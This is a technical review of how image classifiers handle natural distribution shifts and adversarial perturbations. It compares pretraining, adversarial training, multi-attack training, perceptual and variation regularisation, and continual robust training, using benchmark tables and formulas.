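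DINOv2, which learned without captions, was also less accurate on poorly matched images. With MIRO and parameter averaging, its accuracy on OfficeHome was 87.4% on the well-matched images and 58.9% on the others, compared with 90.7% and 60.0% for the open CLIP model. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that the two networks were trained on similar web data, but the result fits just as well with the poorly matched images being harder to classify.

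Difficulty cannot be the full explanation, because the gap between CLIPood and the reference also widens. The next table shows this gap in percentage points, and negative numbers mean CLIPood was ahead.

| Dataset | Gap, well matched | Gap, poorly matched |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 2.7 | 14.9 |
| OfficeHome | −2.4 | −2.0 |
| PACS | 0.1 | 5.7 |
| VLCS | 1.3 | 11.7 |
| Camera traps | 29.9 | 63.3 |
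| Average | 6.3 | 18.7 |

The camera traps account for about two thirds of the average gap on poorly matched images. Without them, the gap still grows, from 0.4 to 7.6 points. These images therefore contain useful information that the reference used but CLIPood did not. Some of it may be specific to the test domain, such as which animals visit a particular camera, and no method could learn that from other locations.

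The results indicate that the methods do learn something new. On poorly matched images, CLIPood beat ordinary fine-tuning by 10 points and CLIP without fine-tuning by 9. On well-matched images, its lead over CLIP without fine-tuning was under 6 points. In PACS, too, CLIPood helped more on poorly matched images. Among 1,065 of these, it corrected 62 of CLIP's 160 mistakes and made 15 new ones. Among 8,621 well-matched images, it corrected 70 mistakes and made 179 new ones. Fine-tuning on other domains therefore helped most where pretraining had left more to learn, but it fell well short of training on the target domain.

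Models still need pretraining to do well on these benchmarks. With parameter averaging, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch averaged 28.0% on all the test images, while the pretrained CLIP transformer averaged 73.6%. The networks also differ in architecture, but that is unlikely to explain a 46-point gap.

How well light fine-tuning works may also depend on how familiar the target data is. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) tried to simulate unseen data by training CLIP to forget DomainNet images until it could not distinguish them from random noise. Methods that tune only a few parameters then helped on test data closer to the pretraining data but did worse on data further away.

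### Specialised data and newer models

Tests published in 2026 suggest that newer general-purpose models have the same weakness. Dong and colleagues tried CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images, without training them on the task. They did very well when the visual style changed. But on actions filmed from the cook's viewpoint in unfamiliar kitchens, the best reached 39.7%, compared with 59.8% for ordinary training on other kitchens.

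The difference is larger for microscope images. In *MicroCLIP* (2026), a model pretrained on microscopy reached 67.7% accuracy on combinations of cell structure and cell line that it had not seen together, while the strongest general-purpose model reached 5.1%. But MicroCLIP's accuracy fell to 34.1% on new cell lines, so pretraining in the right field did not solve the problem.

These comparisons probably exaggerate how poor the general models' visual features are. A model without task training must also have learned what the labels mean, and few web captions name cell lines. In *Roboflow100-VL*, Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) found that general models scored below 2% at locating objects in difficult medical images. They propose giving such models a few labelled examples and detailed descriptions, instead of only pretraining on more images.

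Familiarity also matters outside images. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compared thirteen forecasting methods on data from 2026, recorded after the release of the pretrained models, so no model could have memorised the answers. Pretrained models did best on five of seven groups of series, including weather and air quality. A simple classical method ranked first on electricity, and no method was clearly best on exchange rates.

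The largest gain was on weekly visits to Wikipedia pages, where the best model, a version of TimesFM, had an error 28% lower than the best classical method. TimesFM's developers say Wikipedia visits make up most of its pretraining data. TimesFM also led Chronos, a rival family of models, by more on Wikipedia (0.53 places in the average ranking) than elsewhere (0.09). Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that benchmarks should hold out whole domains, not only recent dates. But the best Chronos model also had an error 26% lower than the best classical method on the weekly series, so TimesFM's heavy pretraining on Wikipedia visits explains little of pretrained models' advantage there.

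## Does adversarial training help with natural shifts?

Adversarial training needs no new pictures, unlike broad pretraining, which helps most when the web already contains pictures like the new ones. It alters existing pictures to make the model fail, then trains the model on the altered pictures. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes why researchers hoped this would also help with natural shifts. Earlier studies had found that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and less on texture, and an object usually keeps its shape when the style or background changes.

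### Synthetic and natural changes

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including 38 corruptions, several strengths of attack and seven natural shifts. Of these models, 86 were trained or designed to be more robust. Effective robustness (accuracy beyond what a model's standard accuracy predicts) on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. Several models did very well on the synthetic tests but gained little or nothing on the newly collected photographs in ImageNetV2.

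Robustness to some single corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than average robustness over all corruptions did. But networks trained on those corruptions were not much more robust to new datasets, so training on a corruption may not help even when it is a good test.

Adversarially trained models did better on video, where a model is counted as right on a frame only if it also gets the neighbouring frames right. Their effective robustness on two such datasets averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points, probably because neighbouring frames, like attacked pictures, differ only slightly from the original. But adversarial training lowers accuracy in general, so adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still less accurate on the worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50, by 8.5 points on one dataset and 0.7 on the other.

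On the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained network with a built-in denoising step was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Its effective robustness was 22.7 points.

Li and colleagues, whose fine-tuning experiments also separated resistance to attacks from accuracy on new styles, suggest that different mechanisms are responsible.

### Would a broader synthetic test predict better?

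Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, found that the choice of corruptions matters. They built their tests in three steps:

1. Take 40 corruptions and measure, for each pair, how much training on one protects a network against the other.
2. Sort the corruptions into six groups with similar patterns of overlap, such as blurs, colour distortions and changes of lighting.
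3. Draw the same number of corruptions at random from each group.

They then measured how well the robustness of 21 models on such tests predicted their robustness on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ImageNet Sketch and ObjectNet. Each row for their own tests gives an average over 1,000 random selections.

| Synthetic test | Average correlation with natural shifts |
|---|---|
| 6 corruptions from 2 groups | 0.67 |
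| 6 corruptions from 6 groups | 0.72 |
| 12 corruptions from 6 groups | 0.74 |
| 18 corruptions from 6 groups | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.70 |

Broader and larger tests predicted only slightly better than ImageNet-C. But on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.86 against 0.79 for the broadest tests.

That 0.86 looks hard to reconcile with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for corruptions on the same dataset. The figures probably differ mainly because Laugros and colleagues measured robustness as the drop in accuracy, without correcting for standard accuracy. More accurate models tend to lose less on both tests, which produces a correlation even if no training method for corruptions helps with new photographs. Their results therefore support using broad synthetic tests to compare models, but are weak evidence for training on synthetic changes.

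### How an attack can favour a spurious feature

Adversarial training can even make a model rely more on spurious features. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) explains this with linear regression.

Suppose the label $y$ equals a core feature $x_1$ plus a little noise, and a spurious feature $x_2$ is a close copy of $x_1$ in the training data. A model that predicts $x_1$ has weights 1 and 0. Splitting the weight equally, so that the model predicts $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$, lowers the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights from 1 to $\sqrt{0.25+0.25}\approx0.71$.

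An attack of $\ell_2$ size $\varepsilon$ can change a linear model's output by at most $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_2$ norm of its weights. That is $\varepsilon$ for the first model but only $0.71\varepsilon$ for the second, because the attacker has to split the same budget between two features.

An $\ell_\infty$ attack can change every feature by $\varepsilon$ at once, so using a second feature does not reduce its effect. The attack moves the output by $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights, which is 1 for both models. If the spurious feature $x_2$ is instead about three times as large as $x_1$, it needs only a third of the weight, so a change of $\varepsilon$ in it moves the output less. Weights of ½ and ⅙ then give the same predictions as before, but their $\ell_1$ norm is only 0.67.

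In general, for an attack limited in the $\ell_p$ norm, Moayeri and colleagues show that

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(y-\theta\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-\theta\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

where $\theta$ is the vector of weights. If the data are Gaussian and the model's ordinary squared error averages $\sigma_\theta^2$, the average loss under attack is

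$$\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

In this numerical example, $x_1$ has variance 1, the noise in $y$ has variance 0.01, the noise in the copy has variance 0.04, and $\varepsilon=0.5$. In the last column, $x_2$ keeps its variance but is no longer related to $x_1$.

| Model | No attack | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack | Copy no longer reliable |
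|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Both features, same scale | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Both features, copy three times as large | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

Ordinary training, without an attack, favours a model that uses only the core feature. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks favours one that uses both the core feature and its copy, and this model has a far higher error when the copy no longer predicts the label. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks favours using both only when the copy has a larger scale than the core feature.

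Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. They acknowledge that the theory has limits. It treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input, but colour and shape, for instance, occupy the same pixels in a photograph. It also describes the goal of adversarial training, not what a network learns from a limited number of examples.

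### Backgrounds in adversarially trained networks

To test the theory on images, Moayeri and colleagues compared ordinary networks with twenty adversarially trained ones on five datasets. The adversarially trained networks were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet against $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks, at five strengths per norm.

- **ImageNet-9** pastes objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from pictures of the same class or from random pictures. The gap between the two accuracies shows how much a network relies on the background. It was larger than for the ordinary network in nine of the ten $\ell_2$ models, but in only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models. For the ResNet-50 trained on the strongest $\ell_2$ attacks, random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 18.9% of its value, against 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.
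- **Waterbirds** required a new last layer, which the researchers trained on top of each frozen network. The gap between birds on their usual and unusual backgrounds grew in all ten $\ell_2$ models and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models.
- **RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M** mark which parts of each picture matter for the label. The researchers added noise to those parts or to the rest and compared the losses in accuracy. Stronger $\ell_2$ training made networks relatively less sensitive to the important parts on both datasets. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks did so only on RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes with very different backgrounds.
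- **ObjectNet** has unusual angles and backgrounds, and adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on it than ordinary networks did. On ImageNet-C, where corruptions damage object and background alike, the share stayed roughly constant.

The first three results are good evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds, especially with $\ell_2$ training. The weaker effect of $\ell_\infty$ training also fits the theory, which does not, however, explain why $\ell_\infty$ training reduced this reliance in some wider networks.

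The ObjectNet result is less convincing, because less accurate networks keep a smaller share of their accuracy there even without adversarial training. Liu and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-101 scored 70.4% on ImageNet and 11.8% on ObjectNet. Two ordinary VGG networks, an older design, scored 69.6% and 71.4% on ImageNet, and 10.4% and 12.5% on ObjectNet. Among more accurate networks, an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B scored 77.1% on ImageNet and 16.5% on ObjectNet, while an ordinary ResNet-101 scored 77.3% and 19.1%. Lower general accuracy therefore explains much of the loss on ObjectNet, though perhaps not all of it.

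Moayeri and colleagues also reversed the experiment. They tinted CIFAR-10 pictures so that red usually went with five of the classes and green with the other five, and trained networks on them normally. The more reliable the tint, the better the networks withstood attacks on test pictures with the same tints. This supports the idea that a spurious feature can be harder to attack than the object itself. It also counts against the common claim that networks are vulnerable to attacks because they use spurious features, since at least some of these features make networks more robust.

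### Does resistance to attacks survive a change of domain?

A hospital may want a model trained on slides from elsewhere to withstand attacks on its own slides. Whether adversarial training raises accuracy on the hospital's ordinary slides is a separate question. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, 2022) measured both robustness to attacks and ordinary accuracy under such shifts.

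They trained ResNet-50s on several domains, weighting the loss on original and attacked images equally, and tested them on a domain left out of training. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. The table shows accuracy, with the last two columns measured under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

| Dataset | New domain, ordinary training | New domain, adversarial training | Training domains, adversarial training under attack | New domain, adversarial training under attack |
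|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| OfficeHome | 58.9% | 52.2% | 52.3% | 34.0% |
| VLCS | 74.6% | 69.2% | 58.8% | 47.1% |
| Camera traps | 44.1% | 27.5% | 52.9% | 4.0% |
| Tumour slides | 93.6% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 61.0% |

Ordinary networks scored at most 0.3% under attack in the new domain, so the adversarially trained networks kept much of their resistance to attacks there, including at the unseen hospital. On PACS, the attack turned about 18% of otherwise correct predictions into errors in the training domains and 25% in the new one. Most of the drop in accuracy under attack between those domains came from the new pictures being harder to classify even without an attack. At new camera locations, however, the attack turned 86% of correct predictions into errors, up from 26% at familiar locations.

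Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures in every new domain, by 2 points on the tumour slides and almost 17 on the camera-trap pictures. TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the predictions for original and attacked pictures, raised accuracy on attacked slides from the new hospital to 67.6%. It lowered accuracy on the unaltered slides slightly further, to 90.5%.

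Alhamoud and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on transfer learning, in which adversarially trained networks were better starting points for new tasks. Developers in that work could fine-tune on data from the new task, which was not possible here.

They also tested robustness that comes with a guarantee. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to a picture many times and returns the most common prediction. If the top class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

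$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the smoothed prediction, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the guarantee covers changes up to 0.64. On PACS, the average guaranteed radius was only about 6% smaller in the new domain. The loss of guaranteed accuracy at the unseen hospital was about four times as large as on PACS. Measures of visual similarity between domains did not predict these losses. Photographs looked the least like the other PACS styles, yet the guarantees carried over to them best.

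Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison in *OODRobustBench*, testing 706 models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a benchmark that includes 23 shifts in the input data. Resistance to attacks generally fell when the data shifted, but models that withstood more attacks on familiar data also withstood more on shifted data, in an almost perfectly straight line. This resembles accuracy on the line, with accuracy under attack on both axes. Developers who worry about attacks therefore have a reason to keep improving robustness on familiar data, though *OODRobustBench* also points to a need for methods that do better on shifted data than this line predicts. Li and colleagues found that extra data, augmentation, newer architectures and some forms of regularisation could improve robustness under shift.

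### Which natural shifts benefit?

The effect of adversarial training on ordinary accuracy depends on what changes in the picture. Liu and colleagues compared networks trained with and without $\ell_\infty$ attacks of up to 4/255. The table shows accuracy with ordinary training and then with adversarial training, except for ImageNet-C, where the score is 100% minus the error relative to an older network. Higher scores are better throughout.

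| Test set | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% → 66.1% | 75.8% → 73.4% | 83.8% → 77.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.3% → 53.0% | 61.6% → 60.4% | 73.7% → 64.9% |
| ObjectNet | 17.9% → 9.1% | 13.2% → 12.7% | 26.3% → 16.5% |
| Unusual viewpoints | 12.5% → 7.5% | 13.3% → 9.4% | 19.9% → 11.5% |
| ImageNet-C | 23.3% → 15.3% | 34.3% → 36.6% | 53.2% → 38.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 35.4% → 40.3% | 32.8% → 50.7% | 51.3% → 56.8% |
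| Stylised ImageNet | 7.4% → 13.2% | 10.9% → 22.2% | 21.5% → 23.6% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 23.0% → 21.8% | 23.7% → 35.7% | 38.2% → 43.6% |

Adversarial training helped most when texture or artistic style changed but the object's shape stayed the same. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose for every architecture tested except a wide ResNet-50. This fits the finding that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape. On new photographs of the same kind, accuracy fell along with ordinary test accuracy. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy when the viewpoint or background changed.

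Of the networks in this comparison, only ViT-B improved on the common corruptions in ImageNet-C. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial attacks act as useful data augmentation for this architecture, which has few built-in assumptions about images and does poorly when trained on ImageNet alone.

More pretraining data helped more than adversarial training, even for changes of style. After pretraining on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K, without adversarial training, ViT-B reached 56.8% on ImageNet-R and ConvNeXt-B reached 62.0%. Both pretrained networks beat their adversarially trained versions on every test in the table. A developer who is not worried about attackers therefore has little reason to choose adversarial training over broader pretraining.

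Other forms of adversarial training may do less harm. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tries to limit the loss of ordinary accuracy by training separate copies of a network on unaltered and attacked images and regularly averaging their parameters. Results may also differ for data other than images. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit for bird recordings.

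A more direct remedy is to change what the attack can do. Robey replaces small pixel changes with a network that has learned a natural change, such as falling snow, and trains a classifier on the altered images it classifies worst. For photographs of street signs, these networks learned the changes from clear pictures and pictures with mild snow, rain or haze. The resulting classifiers did better than the baselines in the worst natural conditions. The method is less general, because the developer has to know which change to expect and have examples of it.

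## Can a model withstand attacks it was not trained on?

A developer can train a network to handle a known change such as falling snow, but an attacker can choose the kind of change after the network is in use. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained one CIFAR-10 network against $\ell_2$ attacks and another against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, then tested each against twelve kinds of attack. The table gives accuracy for some of these attacks. The spatial attack warps the picture slightly, and the recolouring attack changes its colours.

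| Attack in the test | Trained against $\ell_2$ | Trained against $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 85.5% |
| $\ell_2$ | 70.0% | 59.4% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 29.4% | 51.0% |
| Recolouring | 33.7% | 56.3% |
| Snow | 24.6% | 36.8% |
| Spatial | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| All twelve together | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The last row counts a picture as correct only if the network is right under every attack. Ibrahim and colleagues consider this the better measure of security, because a real attacker can try several attacks and keep whichever works. This accuracy can be much lower than the accuracy against any single attack. If two attacks each fool a network on half the pictures, but on different halves, its accuracy against both together is zero.

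The mismatch between threat models described in the first section explains part of this, and it is especially large for the spatial attack. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some pixel values by the full range, about 32 times the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit, but a person would hardly notice. Attacks within one norm can also differ because they search for harmful changes in different ways. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained a network against projected gradient descent (PGD) in the $\ell_2$ norm, its accuracy under that attack could rise while its accuracy under another $\ell_2$ attack fell.

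### Tests with held-out attacks

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun et al., 2019) introduces a benchmark of six attacks that developers should not use in training. They are an $\ell_1$ attack, an elastic warp, changes to the image's compressed JPEG form, fog, snow, and a patterned noise called Gabor noise. Even the fog and snow are designed to cause errors. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness and direction of the snowflakes, and the result can be lighter than random snowfall but more damaging.

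Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the score compares a model $M$ with networks trained against the very attack in the test:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the model's accuracy under attack $A$ at strength $\varepsilon_k$, and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the best accuracy that adversarial training against $A$ achieved at that strength. A score of 50 therefore means half the accuracy of a network trained against that attack. The table shows results on 100 ImageNet classes, with $\ell_\infty$ limits on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

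| Training | Unaltered pictures | Score under $\ell_\infty$ | Mean score, six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, best limit | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$, best limits | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

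Adversarial training also helped against attacks it had not used, since even the weakest of these results is more than double the score for ordinary training. But beyond a limit of 8, stronger $\ell_\infty$ training lowered the score on held-out attacks. A developer who tested only with $\ell_\infty$ attacks would have seen the score keep rising until the limit reached 16 and concluded the network was becoming safer. Adding $\ell_\infty$ attacks to $\ell_2$ training doubled the computation for a gain of 0.2 points.

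Methods that help with natural shifts helped less against unforeseen attacks. Pretraining on about a billion images raised a large network's held-out score from 13.4 to 19.0, and AugMix raised a ResNet-50's from 13.2 to 23.2. Unlike adversarial training, AugMix did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2024) later added eighteen new attacks to the benchmark in *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*.

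### Training on several attacks

The obvious remedy is to train on more than one attack. Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two ways to combine attacks $A_1,\dots,A_n$:

$$L_{\mathrm{avg}}=\mathbb{E}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(A_i(x)),y),\qquad L_{\max}=\mathbb{E}\,\max_i\,\ell(f(A_i(x)),y)$$

If three attacks on a picture give losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, average training uses their mean, 0.6. Maximum training uses the largest loss, 1.1, so only the third attack affects the update. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that average training amounts to ordinary training with attacks as domains, while maximum training resembles worst-case training.

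Maini, Wong and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), combine the attacks inside the search for a harmful change. Each step of their method, multi steepest descent, works as follows:

1. Start from the current change to the picture.
2. Take one step of each attack separately, for example in the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, and move each result back within its own limit.
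3. Keep whichever result gives the highest loss, and start the next step from there.

Maximum training runs each attack to the end before choosing one. The worst-step method can switch between norms during an attack, so it can find changes that no single attack would.

Wang and colleagues' method averages the parameters of separately trained copies of a network. They also tried copies that specialise in different norms. Their comparison on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 shows the trade-offs of each approach.

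| Training | Unaltered pictures | $\ell_\infty$ attacks | $\ell_2$ attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 84.3% | 44.4% | 57.0% |
| Average of $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ | 85.6% | 39.5% | 61.3% |
| Worst step | 82.9% | 46.1% | 59.0% |
| Averaged copies for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ | 86.9% | 46.2% | 65.1% |

Average training gained four points against $\ell_2$ attacks and lost five against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The averaged copies outperformed $\ell_\infty$ training in all three columns, but they had been trained on both attacks.

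Attacking every picture in several ways is also slow. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) proposes picking attacks at random during training, on the grounds that training has to cover the whole threat model but doesn't need to use every attack at once.

### Attacks as domains

Ibrahim and colleagues extended the comparison with domain generalisation by treating each type of attack as a domain. A method that evens out performance across domains might then also help with new attacks, so they chose V-REx, which penalises the variance of the domain losses. This approach was far from certain to work, because V-REx had not beaten ordinary training on DomainBed, and attacks change throughout training as they adapt to the network.

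In an initial test, a vision transformer had to identify which of nine attacks had produced a given change to a picture of an aeroplane. It was right 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, so the attacks produce distinguishable changes, though with some overlap.

The main experiments start with average or worst-step training and add the variance penalty once accuracy on the training attacks stops improving. In the most successful version, the training domains are unaltered images, PGD in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and two attacks that use different search methods, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. The test adds PGD in other norms, stronger versions of the training attacks, and AutoAttack.

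On MNIST, with a small three-layer network, accuracy against all attacks together rose from 3.4% with average training to 25.9% with V-REx. Accuracy against the training attacks together hardly changed (63.2% and 63.4%), so the gain came from unseen attacks. Most of it came from a stronger DeepFool attack, where accuracy rose from 7.1% to 64.8%. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.0% to 90.0%, possibly because V-REx pushes the losses towards equality, which a model can achieve partly by getting worse at the easy domains.

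The next table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. No model was trained on the spatial or recolouring attacks. "All attacks" excludes these two and the common corruptions.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | All attacks together | Spatial attack | Recolouring attack | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 80.8% | 16.9% | 12.1% | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Average | 80.0% | 14.2% | 4.0% | 24.5% | 26.5% |
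| Average with V-REx | 76.8% | 23.5% | 31.8% | 63.5% | 48.2% |
| Worst step | 78.6% | 16.5% | 17.6% | 56.0% | 42.1% |
| Worst step with V-REx | 77.4% | 19.6% | 22.7% | 58.2% | 51.2% |

Without V-REx, training on several attacks was no better against all attacks together than training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone. V-REx raised accuracy against the combined attacks to 23.5%, from 16.9% for the best earlier method. The spatial attack gives the clearest evidence of generalisation, because it doesn't work by adding a small change to each pixel value. Accuracy under it rose from 4.0% to 31.8%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by about three points.

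The totals for all attacks depend on which attacks are included. Ibrahim and colleagues left out one attack on each dataset because they judged its settings too strong. On MNIST it was PGD with a limit of 0.4, the same limit as the DeepFool attack that accounted for most of the gain. The networks with V-REx scored 4.0% and 5.3% against the omitted attacks, so including them would have reduced the totals from 25.9% and 23.5% to those levels or lower. They do report these scores and state that their results do not guarantee anything about attacks they did not try.

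The last column measures accuracy on computer-generated noise, blur and weather, where training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone was still ahead. These figures look odd because an undefended network scored only 21.8%, whereas networks with standard training reached about 73% on corrupted CIFAR-10 in the AugMix experiments. The ranking of the methods may therefore be less reliable than the gaps between them suggest. The networks and datasets are also small and old by current standards. Training on this mix of attacks took about eight times as much computation as training on PGD in three norms.

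### Perceptual adversarial training

Instead of listing attacks, a developer could try to cover every change that people cannot see. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, approximate this set with a distance called LPIPS, which compares how a neural network responds to two pictures. Both pictures go through a fixed network. At each layer, the method rescales the responses so that no layer or position dominates, then joins them into one long vector $\phi(x)$. The distance is

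$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Slightly warping a picture changes many pixel values but leaves most shapes and textures in place, so the LPIPS distance can be small when the $\ell_2$ distance is large. LPIPS is useful only if it matches human judgement, so Laidlaw and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk how visible seven types of attack were at several strengths. LPIPS agreed well with their answers.

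The attack looks for a picture $\tilde x$ that maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\,d(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero within the limit $\varepsilon$ and grows beyond it. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack in the usual training loop. On 100 ImageNet classes, the resulting network reached 32.5% accuracy against five attacks together ($\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$, JPEG, spatial and recolouring), none of which it had trained on. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks gave 12.3%, and training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks gave 0.5%.

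The perceptual attack still reduced the accuracy of the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4%. The method also does not cover visible attacks, such as a printed patch on a road sign, and its success depends on the set-up. When Ibrahim and colleagues ran the published code on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 instead of the original ResNet-50, accuracy against all their attacks was only 3.8%.

### Variation regularisation

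Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, note that the perceptual attack already contains a large part of the attacks in Laidlaw and colleagues' test. They use a stricter definition, in which an unforeseen attacker has a larger threat model $T$ that includes every change in the training threat model $S$ and others. They ask how much higher the loss can be under $T$ than under $S$.

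The answer depends on how far an attacker can move the network's features $h$. They define the variation under a threat model $N$ as the average, over pictures, of the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions $u$ and $v$:

$$\mathcal{V}(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{u,v\,\in\,N(x)}\|h(u)-h(v)\|_2\Big]$$

If the classifier on top of the features and the loss change by at most $\sigma$ and $\rho$ times as much as their inputs, then

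$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\le\rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal{V}(h,T)$$

The developer cannot measure variation under an unknown $T$, so the method needs a link between the two sets. For linear features, doubling the attacker's limit doubles the variation. If the variation is 0.3 at the training limit and $\rho=\sigma=1$, the loss at twice that limit is at most 0.6 higher. Halving the variation in training halves this bound.

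The link breaks in ordinary training, which allows no changes to the input. Variation in training is then always zero, so it can't be used to predict variation under any attack. Dai and colleagues have not proved that the link exists for neural networks, but in 315 saved versions of a ResNet-18, variation under larger $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ threat models stayed below a fixed multiple of the variation in training.

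The method adds $\lambda$ times the variation under $S$ to the adversarial training loss. The table shows its results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The last column combines the training attack with stronger $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the spatial attack and recolouring.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Training attack | Training and spatial attacks | All attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
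| $\ell_2$ | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| $\ell_2$ with regularisation | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| $\ell_\infty$ with regularisation | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |

The gains on the spatial attack are large even though the theory does not cover that attack. With $\ell_\infty$ training, however, the method lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten points. Dai and colleagues also warn that the bound can be too loose to predict the actual loss.

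Regularisation made perceptual training less sensitive to its limit. With a limit of 0.5, regularisation raised accuracy against four attacks together from 2.1% to 24.9%, though it lowered accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack from 38.8% to 31.4%. With a limit of 1, it raised the combined accuracy by only one point, from 27.8%.

### Updating a model when new attacks appear

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues accept that no initial training will cover every attack. In continual robust training, the developer trains the network against the attacks known at the start and briefly fine-tunes it whenever a new one appears. This fine-tuning can make the network less robust to the earlier attacks. After a network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks was fine-tuned on the spatial attack alone, its accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%.

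To limit this, they penalise the largest distance an attack can move the network's output scores from their values on the unaltered picture. They prove that the difference in loss between any two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of these distances for the two attacks, plus a sampling term. With the penalty, accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%.

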